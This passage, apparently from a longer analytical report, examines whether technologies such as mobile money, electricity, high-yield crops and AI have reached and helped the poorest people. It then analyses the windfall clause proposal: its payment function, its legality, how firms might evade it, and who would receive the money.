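An earlier paper by Jack and Suri, *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), helps to explain why. When illness, a lost job or a bad harvest hit a household that didn't use M-PESA, its consumption fell by 7 per cent on average. Households that used it didn't have to cut back, largely because relatives and friends could send them money cheaply from far away. This benefit should matter a great deal to anyone concerned with a floor under living standards, because it keeps people from becoming poorer as well as helping them to become better off, although it is worth most to people who know somebody with money to send.

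Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) disputed the estimate of poverty reduction, objecting that many new small businesses fail or take customers from existing ones, and that easy digital credit can leave poor families in debt. Agents also didn't choose their locations at random, so some of the places that gained many agents may have been improving anyway. Even if the estimate is right, it counts households that crossed a poverty line, so the poorest may have gained little.

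The evidence on fast internet is weaker. Around 2010, new undersea cables brought much faster connections to Africa. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Hjort and Poulsen compared places close to the land network that carried the new traffic with places further away, before and after the cables arrived. Employment rose by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the data set, and less educated workers gained too.

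David Roodman re-examined this study in 2024 and found that most of its results didn't hold up when he located the surveyed places differently or redrew the zone that counted as connected. Most of the location data was too imprecise for a zone as narrow as the original, so the study probably put many people in the wrong group. The cables may still have created jobs, but the study is now weak evidence that they did.

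### High-yield crops

The Green Revolution brought new varieties of wheat, rice and other crops that produced much more grain from the same land. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different times, so countries that already grew mostly wheat or rice could benefit earlier than countries that relied on other crops. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) used these differences in timing to estimate the effects. It estimated that the new varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that income per person in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come ten years later.

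These are among the largest gains measured for any technology in poor countries, but they are national averages and don't show whether the poorest shared in them. The best argument that they did is that poor people spend much of their income on food, and higher yields make food cheaper, even for landless labourers. The main exception is farmers who couldn't use the new seeds. They had the same harvest as before and sold any surplus at a lower price, so some of them may have ended up worse off.

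### What decided whether the poorest gained

Low prices brought technologies into people's homes but didn't make them useful. In Kenya, the average family gained little even from a free electricity connection. But price helps explain why phones spread faster than electricity. One tower serves everyone within range, while the grid needs poles and wires to each house, which cost more than most rural families can pay. Phone companies could therefore profit where an electricity company would have needed a large subsidy.

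People also need other things to make use of a technology. Lee and colleagues used the randomly assigned prices in their experiment to compare households that would connect only if it was free or very cheap with households willing to pay more. Among those willing to pay more, the number of types of appliance owned rose by 83 per cent, and people seemed more likely to find work or start a business. Appliance ownership didn't rise in the other group. Before the experiment, the group willing to pay more earned about twice as much as the other ($24 a month compared with $12), and more of them had been to secondary school and had bank accounts.

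Many of these differences in benefit could be due to chance, and a household's measured wealth and education didn't reliably predict how much it gained. But the pattern makes sense, since an electricity connection is worth more to someone who can afford a refrigerator or a sewing machine. It means giving everyone the same technology can help the less poor without helping the poorest.

Rural electrification in the United States suggests what programmes in poorer countries may have lacked. When the American programme began in 1935, income per person was about eight times as high as in Kenya or India when their programmes began. The government lent money to farm cooperatives, helped families buy appliances and taught farmers to use electricity for irrigation and for cooling milk. Lee and colleagues suspect that this support explains part of the programme's success. A later study they cite found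 that electricity in India created more jobs outside farming in villages where the price of a local crop, guar, happened to be booming.

The technology also has to suit what poor people do. The first high-yield varieties were of wheat and rice, which suited much of Asia. Many African farmers grew cassava, millet or sorghum, and breeders had few good varieties of these crops until the 1980s. Cheaper rice seed would not have helped a farmer whose land was too dry for rice. Price information was similarly limited outside places like northern Kerala, and an AI system's fertiliser recommendations won't help farmers who can't buy fertiliser.

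Companies have little reason to invent things for people who can't pay, so public money has often been necessary. Charitable foundations and governments paid for much of the research behind the Green Revolution, and the research centres shared their seeds freely with poor countries. Farmers could save part of a wheat or rice harvest to plant the next year instead of buying new seed. In Kerala, private companies built the phone network, but public and cooperative credit had already freed fishermen to use it.

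Public provision isn't enough by itself, as the Kenyan and Rwandan grids show. A government that wants to help the poorest has to ask what stands in their way, which may be the lack of a road or a loan. Cash may also help them more than the technology would.

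## Is AI reaching poor people, and does it help them?

AI has reached poorer countries much faster than electricity or computers did, but very few people in the poorest countries use it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 per cent of the traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Many of these countries adopted it within months of its launch.

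AI use still differs enormously between rich and poor countries. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. These percentages exclude people who are offline. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, but only 32 per cent in low-income countries. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives about 230 ChatGPT users per 1,000 people in high-income countries and about 2 per 1,000 in low-income ones. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different years, but the difference in dates can't explain a gap of about a hundred to one.

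Figures for developing countries as a group can hide how little AI is used in the poorest ones. More than half of the people who used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries, a group that includes China and Brazil. But less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

### Counting users and counting use

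Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in 147 economies who use AI tools, not only ChatGPT. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with anonymised records from Microsoft's own products and adjusts them for differences in device access and phone use.

The table shows how the estimates have changed. The 2025 figures come from a January report by Microsoft (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from a May report by Microsoft (2026). The newest come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's September report.

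| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between their shares of users has hardly changed. Over the whole period, the South's share grew by 24 per cent, from a lower starting level, and the North's by 26 per cent. Poor countries are not catching up on either measure. For the worst-off, the level of use matters more than the gap, and about 84 per cent of working-age people in the South still don't use these tools.

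The average for the Global South also combines countries with very different rates of AI use. iAfrica reports that 23.1 per cent of working-age South Africans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 10.1 per cent of Nigerians. An earlier Microsoft study put some of the least developed countries below 10 per cent.

Microsoft's method is probably least accurate for the poorest people, because it relies on activity on the company's own platforms and has to infer more about places where few people own a computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure covers people aged 15 to 64 who used AI through a website or app, so it leaves out younger children, many of whom are among the world's poorest people. It would also miss a farmer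 who benefits from a rain forecast that an official made with AI.

Someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts as a user, just like someone who works with it all day. Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring how intensively people use AI. It compares a country's share of all use of Claude, the company's chatbot, with its share of the working-age population, so a country that scores 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore's score is 23 times Nigeria's, while its share of users, by Microsoft's measure, is only about six times as high. The gap between these two ratios may partly reflect who chooses Claude, but we would also expect it if the typical Nigerian user did much less with AI than the typical Singaporean user.

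Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with conversations from November 2025 and found "no evidence that low use countries are catching up" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*). It also found that coursework was most common in the lowest-income countries, so many users there are presumably students, who are seldom among the poorest people in a poor country. India accounts for 5.8 per cent of all Claude use, more than any country except the United States, but Anthropic describes adoption within India as concentrated.

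Businesses in some developing countries are closer to American ones in their use of AI. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The firms mostly used chatbots to look things up, write and translate. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, which excludes people such as roadside vegetable sellers, and none of the six countries is low-income. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of people work in firms with fewer than ten workers, and more than half work for themselves.

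### Phones, data and language

Two billion people remain offline, most of them in places with mobile coverage. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of a 3G network or better, but only 76 per cent uses the internet, so roughly a fifth of humanity has coverage and doesn't use it. Other obstacles must be keeping these people offline, such as the cost of a phone or not being able to read. The table shows how far apart the richest and poorest countries are.

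| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

More people in low-income countries own a basic phone than a smartphone, so many phones there can't run an app. People in the countryside are also less connected than people in towns (63 per cent against 82 worldwide), and women are less connected than men (74 per cent against 79).

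AI models have become considerably cheaper to use, and companies offer some good ones as free downloads. This helps the poorest less than we might hope, because the model is often the cheapest thing they would need. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, compared with 1.2 per cent worldwide. Someone who lives on half the average income would have to spend 12.2 per cent of their income on the same plan, even if the chatbot were free.

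Cheaper models do help whoever pays to run a service for other people. A charity or health ministry can answer many more questions on the same budget, and people can ask them by text message or ordinary phone call. Voice calls are especially valuable because 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. Starting in schools is harder because, in 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in the region had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access.

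An AI service offered by phone is useful only if it can handle the caller's language. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than countries with similar incomes and internet access. The report also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, about twice as many as ITU counts as offline. Its figure is presumably higher because it also counts people who are online but lack a computer or reliable power.

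### What happened when people got the tools

People can have access to an AI tool without benefiting from it. In Kenya, owners of small businesses could ask an AI assistant on WhatsApp for advice on managing stock, answering customers and producing marketing material. The World Bank reports that only businesses already performing well benefited, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and at applying it.

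This resembles the Kenyan experiment with electricity, in which families willing to pay more for a connection acquired more appliances. A chatbot can suggest ten ways to increase sales, but the owner still has to see which two would work on that street, and may need money to try them. Under maximin, the result is no worse than having no adviser, provided the weaker businesses lose nothing. But if two shops compete for the same customers, better marketing by the stronger one may take sales from the weaker one. Readers could miss that loss if a trial reported only the average effect.

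Tutoring has produced more encouraging results. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 per student. That is a very large effect for roughly 35 hours of practice. However, it is an average, and children who can't read can't use a text-based tutor. Children out of school may also miss a programme run through schools.

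The design of the tutor probably matters a lot. The World Bank mentions early signs that students elsewhere let AI do some of their thinking, so we can't assume that a general chatbot would have the same effect as a structured course. Teachers also need help using AI. In Sierra Leone, they used AI tools more when someone had shown them how to fit the tools into their work. They also increasingly turned to an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of searching the web, partly because it was cheaper.

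Most health studies measure steps towards better health, such as knowledge or screening, rather than health itself. In a randomised trial of the PROMPTS chatbot in 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used it knew more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. This should save lives where the care is good, but a woman gains very little if she walks two hours to a clinic that has no medicine. Women who never visit a clinic may never hear of the service. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images raised the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent, but the benefit again depends on whether patients can get treatment.

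According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to raise their spending on the farm by as much as a third, and left others with net savings of up to $560. These are the largest effects, not the typical ones, and higher spending is a gain only if the harvest repays it. The forecasts reached people who had got little information from the government before, which is a good sign. But people need land to act on a forecast, and landless labourers might even lose work if farmers who expect a bad season plant less.

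None of these results shows that the least advantaged participants gained as much as the others, and the Kenyan business trial suggests they gained less. The tutoring and health programmes may well have helped poor families, since they worked through schools and clinics and required little of their users. To find out, researchers would have to report results separately for the poorest participants and record who never took part.

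### Call centres and factories

AI can also affect people who never use it, by changing which jobs are available. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income ones.

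Generative AI would hardly change the other 79 per cent or so of jobs in poorer countries. The poorest people probably do most of these jobs, such as farm labour and selling from a stall, so generative AI would neither replace them directly nor make them much more productive. The figures show which tasks AI could do in the jobs people have now. They don't predict how many people will lose their work, and they leave out jobs that employers would otherwise have created later.

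The jobs that poor countries hoped to create are the greater worry. India and the Philippines have created many jobs in call centres, data processing and back-office work for companies abroad, and AI increasingly does this kind of work. In 2025, jobs outsourced to developing countries through one major online freelance platform fell by 39 per cent, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. In India, employers posted fewer vacancies for the white-collar occupations most exposed to generative AI, and people looking for a first job were hit hardest. The same happened to highly educated beginners in China.

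Some other studies suggest that AI will increase outsourcing, because a worker in Manila who can do twice as much is better value for a foreign client. Others find no measurable effect. The fall on one platform is also weak evidence about the whole industry, since clients can stop posting short freelance jobs overnight, while a company with a call centre is committed to contracts and a building. But AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than the chatbots that most of these studies examined, so the studies probably understate AI's future effects.

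Few call-centre workers are among the worst-off over their whole lives, even if they lose their jobs. Their jobs matter to poorer people mainly because the workers spend their wages nearby and send money to relatives, and because a farmer's children can aim for the same work. If these jobs disappear, the lowest incomes may not fall, but fewer people will rise above them.

Factories have lifted far more people out of poverty than call centres have, and the threat from AI to factory jobs is less immediate. If robots learn to do complex tasks, low wages will attract fewer manufacturers to poor countries, as Trammell and Patel's argument about full automation suggests. So far, though, AI has created a good deal of manufacturing work. About half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. None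 of these is among the poorest countries, most of which lack both the factories and the power supply to make such products.

AI companies have also created some new outsourced work, though much of it pays badly. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled data to train leading AI models earned only $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. An eight-hour day at the lowest rate paid $10.56. A worker who supports a family on that is poor, but probably not as poor as a neighbour with no work. Someone concerned with the worst-off can therefore object to the low pay without wanting the work to disappear.

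### Expertise where there are no experts

The World Bank thinks that developing countries have more to gain from AI than richer ones, and less to fear. Its main reason is that these countries have too few skilled workers. It takes a generation to train enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and AI could supply some of their knowledge within a decade. The global shortage of radiologists, for instance, is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

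This argument compares AI with the help that people can actually get. A tool that makes more mistakes than a good specialist may still greatly help someone who would otherwise see nobody, though it would be a poor choice for a patient in London. In some cases the tool is better than the local expert. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers did.

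The comparison is less favourable when a tool doesn't suit the place where it is used. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, which would be a serious expense for a poor patient. A British system for identifying COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam. A system that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because their clinics were lit differently from the places where its training pictures were taken. Developers can correct such faults if they test the tools locally, and the World Bank expects the largest benefits to come from adapting existing models in this way.

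In Bangladesh, an AI system used mobile phone data to decide which households were poor enough for cash transfers, and it was less accurate than traditional methods. Households that hardly use a phone leave few records, so such a system may be worst at finding the people who most need the money.

AI can also reach people without phones if governments use it in their own work. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. Parties whose cases are settled sooner benefit without needing a device. The World Bank favours such uses over chatbots for the public, partly because they don't depend on citizens' skills or connections. But they require good records, and many poor governments keep theirs on paper or in old computer systems. Of 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, which suggests that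 few of these governments are ready, though publishing a strategy doesn't prove that a government can use AI well.

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 per cent a year to 4.9 in developing economies, and from 1.2 per cent to 3.6 in advanced ones. After ten years at the higher rate, developing economies would produce about 8 per cent more than they would have without AI, but they would catch up with advanced economies more slowly. If these rates continued, their output relative to that of advanced economies would take about 56 years to double with AI, compared with about 25 without it.

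Anyone who judges by the condition of the worst-off should accept this trade if the extra 8 per cent reaches them, though an egalitarian might regret it. There is some reason to doubt that the gain will reach the worst-off, since Ravallion estimates that the consumption floor barely rose during three decades of growth.

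## How does a windfall clause work, and who would receive its money?

People too poor to use AI could still gain from it if someone gave them part of the profits. Under a windfall clause, an AI firm promises to give away a share of its profits if they ever become enormous, while that still seems unlikely. The name comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a detailed proposal, though they weren't confident that anyone should adopt it.

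### From promise to payment

The clause is a contract between a firm, the signatory, and a distributor, the organisation that will receive the money and spend it. It works in four steps:

1. The firm signs before it has a serious prospect of windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues roughly define these as annual profits of at least 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.
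2. Each year, the firm divides its profits before tax, including those of its subsidiaries, by gross world product.
3. A formula, the windfall function, converts this share into a sum of money.
4. The firm pays the distributor, which spends the money for the benefit of humanity.

O'Keefe and colleagues give an example function that works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket.

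| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm's profits equal 2 per cent of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the next 0.9 and a fifth of the last 1. As a percentage of gross world product, it owes

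0 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.209,

or about 10 per cent of its profits.

The report's other example is a firm that makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when gross world product is 268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first 268 billion, 24.12 billion on the next 2.412 trillion and 464 billion on the remaining 2.32 trillion. In total it owes 488.12 billion dollars and keeps about 90 per cent of its profits.

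The higher rates apply only to additional profits, so the total payment never jumps. A firm whose profits equal 1 per cent of gross world product gives away 0.9 per cent of them, and a firm whose profits equal 10 per cent gives away 18 per cent.

### What Nvidia and Alphabet would owe

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1 per cent of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips for AI, and Alphabet, which owns Google, now seem to have passed 0.1 per cent.

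Nvidia (2026) reported pre-tax profits of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026. With the half-year results it published in August, the total for the year to July is $229.7 billion. The news site Verdict reports that Alphabet's net income was $132.2 billion in 2025, so Alphabet's pre-tax profits must have been higher. The table uses a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly the current figure at market exchange rates.

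| Firm and year | Profits before tax | Share of gross world product | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.12% | $0.21 billion |
| Nvidia, to July 2026 | $229.7 billion | 0.19% | $1.10 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | over $132.2 billion | over 0.11% | over $0.12 billion |

Both firms are in the 1 per cent bracket. Nvidia's payment would already be larger than the table shows. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October, which implies pre-tax profits of at least $257 billion over the year to October and a payment of at least $1.4 billion.

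What a company owes depends on how the contract measures the world economy. Nvidia's profits for the year to January exceed 0.1 per cent of gross world product only if gross world product is below $141 trillion. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries makes gross world product much larger, and Alphabet might then owe nothing.

Based on Nvidia's figure for July, the two firms would owe about $1.2 billion a year. If this were shared among the 824 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $1.50 a year. The 20 per cent rate would begin at profits of $1.2 trillion, about five times what Nvidia earned in the year to July. Profits that large are less unlikely than they must have seemed in 2020. Nvidia's profits in the first half of this financial year were 2.7 times those of a year earlier, though few companies can keep growing at that rate.

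### Six aims for the function

O'Keefe and colleagues judge a windfall function by six aims. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes (transparency). The payment should adjust to the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough for the problems it addresses (adequacy). Firms should begin paying small amounts before they reach windfall profits (pre-windfall commitment). A firm should always keep more money when it earns more (incentive alignment), and signing the clause shouldn't leave it unable to compete with firms that haven't signed (competitiveness).

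Adequacy conflicts most obviously with competitiveness. Investors tend to prefer a firm that keeps all its profits, so a high rate could help a rival that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares, while letting the firm sell new investors shares with a stronger claim to the profits. This would make raising money easier, but would put those investors ahead of the people the clause is meant to help.

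Small early payments give the distributor practice and make it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. But they are also the payments a firm is most likely to owe, so they make signing less attractive. The sudden increase in the rate from 1 to 20 per cent might tempt a firm to hold its profits down. A gradual increase would avoid the jump, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

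Measuring a firm's profits against gross world product can work against the worst-off. If gross world product doubled to $240 trillion and Nvidia's profits stayed at $229.7 billion, the company would owe nothing, although someone living on $2 a day would need as much help as before. The payment also depends on how many firms share the profits. One firm with profits of 10 per cent of gross world product would owe $2.17 trillion, while ten firms with 1 per cent each would together owe only $108 billion. Charging the single firm more makes sense if the aim is to limit the concentration of wealth, but dividing the profits among ten firms does not make the poorest people any better off.

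### Is the promise legal?

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, which could limit their power to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there allow reasonable charitable gifts and largely trust directors' judgement about what benefits the company.

To decide how large a gift a company can reasonably make, Delaware courts look to the federal tax rules, which let companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the court upheld a gift that some parties valued at 15 to 17 per cent of the company's net income. Under the illustrative function, windfall clause payments exceed 10 per cent of profits once profits pass about 1.9 per cent of gross world product.

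O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors make it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The whole company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were eventually worth more than $5.3 billion. The pay would look absurd if judged by the options' eventual value, but it was probably reasonable at the time.

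To estimate the expected cost of a clause, they suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount future payments by 10 per cent a year, so that the expected cost in billions of dollars is

0.01 × (488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ + 488.12 × 0.9⁴² + …) = 0.649.

This is $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. That figure comes from multiplying by 0.9 for each year, but discounting at 10 per cent normally means dividing by 1.1, which gives $1.08 billion. Either amount is small for a large technology company.

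The argument is much weaker for a firm that is close to a windfall. If a firm had a one-in-ten chance of owing the same amount starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, which directors could hardly justify by better public relations. The promise is therefore easiest to defend in court for the firms least likely to have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this problem and urge firms to sign early.

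Once a firm has signed, its shareholders would find the contract hard to undo. They generally have three years to bring a case, and later payments don't restart that period. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a Delaware court applied this rule to a company's payments under a ten-year contract for ships. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent third party, which here would be the distributor. This reasoning seems sound, but a windfall clause would be an unusual contract, and a court might depart from precedent.

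### How a firm could escape

A firm might try to get around the clause by moving its profits to a subsidiary, paying them to shareholders first or selling its AI to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues have a reasonable answer to each. The contract can cover subsidiaries, the law limits dividends to what is left after a company's debts, and the price of a sale would count towards the firm's profits.

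It is harder to prevent a firm from spending its revenue before it becomes profit. O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary investment as a way to keep profits low, but a firm in a close race may have good commercial reasons to spend nearly everything it earns. The distributor would get little in either case, and it would often be hard to tell whether the firm was cheating.

A firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could hire better lawyers than the distributor's, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs and letting the distributor use the firm's own AI in court. They admit that such measures can't remove the danger.

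The two parties to a contract can also usually agree to change it. The poorest people would not be parties, so a weak or friendly distributor could release the firm from its promise without their consent. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting outsiders sue a distributor that misuses the money, and the same right could cover a distributor that releases the firm. The danger that a firm will abandon its promise is real. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian? (2025)* argues that OpenAI's egalitarian aims gave way to profit even without a windfall.

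Governments might also tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national one. Whether the tax is global or national matters greatly to poor people abroad, because governments spend most of their revenue at home.

### When firms gain from joining

Firms might sign a windfall clause to please their customers and employees, to make governments less likely to seize their profits, or to make the race to build AI less dangerous. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied the last reason in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a clause to an existing model of such a race.

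In the model, each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A number *e*, called enmity, measures how much firms dislike losing to a rival. At 0 they don't mind losing, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

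If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Let *d* measure how much firms dislike giving the money away, from 0 if it is as good as keeping it to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Firms then behave as if their enmity were

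*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

If *d* is 0.4, a pledge of 71 per cent lowers the enmity in the example from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader chooses full safety. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the other firm's from 0.20 to 0.57. Both gain because avoiding disaster is worth more to them than the money they give up.

Firms can also join early, before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent. Pledging the entire prize removes this risk, and both firms expect to gain from doing so if *d* is no more than about 0.4. This limit is higher when there are more firms, when their capabilities are closer together or when they have a stronger dislike of losing, since they then give up less by pledging the prize.

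Once firms know who is ahead, some clause benefits all of them if *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. This limit is at least one half, so firms that joined early would usually rather keep the clause than have none, though the leader might want to reduce the pledge. But a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would gain nothing from a clause.

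These results depend on strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, everyone trusts the winner to pay, and a disaster hurts all firms equally. The results also assume that firms can't earn windfall profits without risking disaster. If a firm could make a fortune from safe AI, joining would cost it money without protecting it from anything.

The pledges that work in the model are also far larger than those in O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative function. Under that function, even a firm earning 10 per cent of gross world product would give away only 18 per cent of its profits. In the example with a lead of 0.2, an 18 per cent pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.45. So we can't use the model to argue that the function would make AI much safer.

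Who receives the money also affects whether a firm joins. A firm that cares little about poor people abroad will have a high *d*, so it may join only if the money goes to causes it prefers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing the prize equally between two rivals removes the incentive to deploy AI too early, and suggests a windfall clause as one way to share it. But the clause pays a distributor, not the losing firm, so the argument holds only to the extent that the losing firm values how the distributor uses the money.

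### The poorest, everyone or projects?

In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that the report focused mainly on getting companies to commit, and that how to use the money needed much more work. An appendix sketches three possible distributors of the money.

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to the projects that improved welfare most per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Many of these projects would probably be in the poorest countries, where money can do the most good. But O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the fund might need to give every country a fixed amount to be politically acceptable, so some of the money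 would go to rich countries.

The Windfall Trust would make everyone alive an equal beneficiary, except possibly children. Leaving children out would be a serious mistake if the aim is to help the worst-off, since more than half of the people who are poor by the UN's index are children. The trust could pay out the money or invest it for later generations. It might also buy the AI firm, which O'Keefe and colleagues think could appeal to the firm's investors because some of the money would return to them.

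The AI for Good Fund would finance separate teams, which O'Keefe and colleagues call pods, to work in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Each team would have to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and either use AI or address its effects. The goals include ending poverty, but a team could also help workers in rich countries who had lost their jobs to AI. This plan seems the least likely to reach the poorest people, because they often lack what they would need to benefit from AI and might gain more from cash or a road.

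| | Who gets the money? | Who decides? | What are the poorest sure to get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Projects that do the most good | Expert managers | Nothing |
| Windfall Trust | Everyone equally | Trustees | An equal share of whatever the trust pays out |
| AI for Good Fund | Projects that use AI or address its effects | An oversight body and its teams | Nothing |

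An equal share might be small. If the $488 billion from the 2060 example were divided among today's population, each person would get about $60 a year, or 16 cents a day. Dividing it among only the poorest tenth would give each of them ten times as much, about $1.64 a day. Either amount would buy more in a poor country than in the United States.

O'Keefe and colleagues would not simply give everyone cash, citing a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that programmes such as malaria prevention do more good per dollar than cash grants. That may well be true on average, but a malaria programme in one district does nothing for a hungry family in another. The projects with the largest total benefit can therefore leave the lowest living standard unchanged.

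They also leave open whether the money should go to people AI has harmed or to the poorest people. The conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), promises benefits for humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms caused by the AI that produced the windfall. That wording favours an office worker who has lost a job to AI over a poorer farmer who never had such a job.

The five people in outcome A live on 2, 6, 20, 200 and 2,000 dollars a day. A windfall clause might take 10 dollars a day from the richest person. If all five share the money equally, the lowest income rises to 4 dollars. If it goes to the poorest first, the two poorest people both reach 9 dollars. If it pays for a project that helps only the third person, the lowest income stays at 2 dollars. The windfall function sets the amount taken, but it doesn't determine who benefits.

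### Adding a floor to the clause: an analysis

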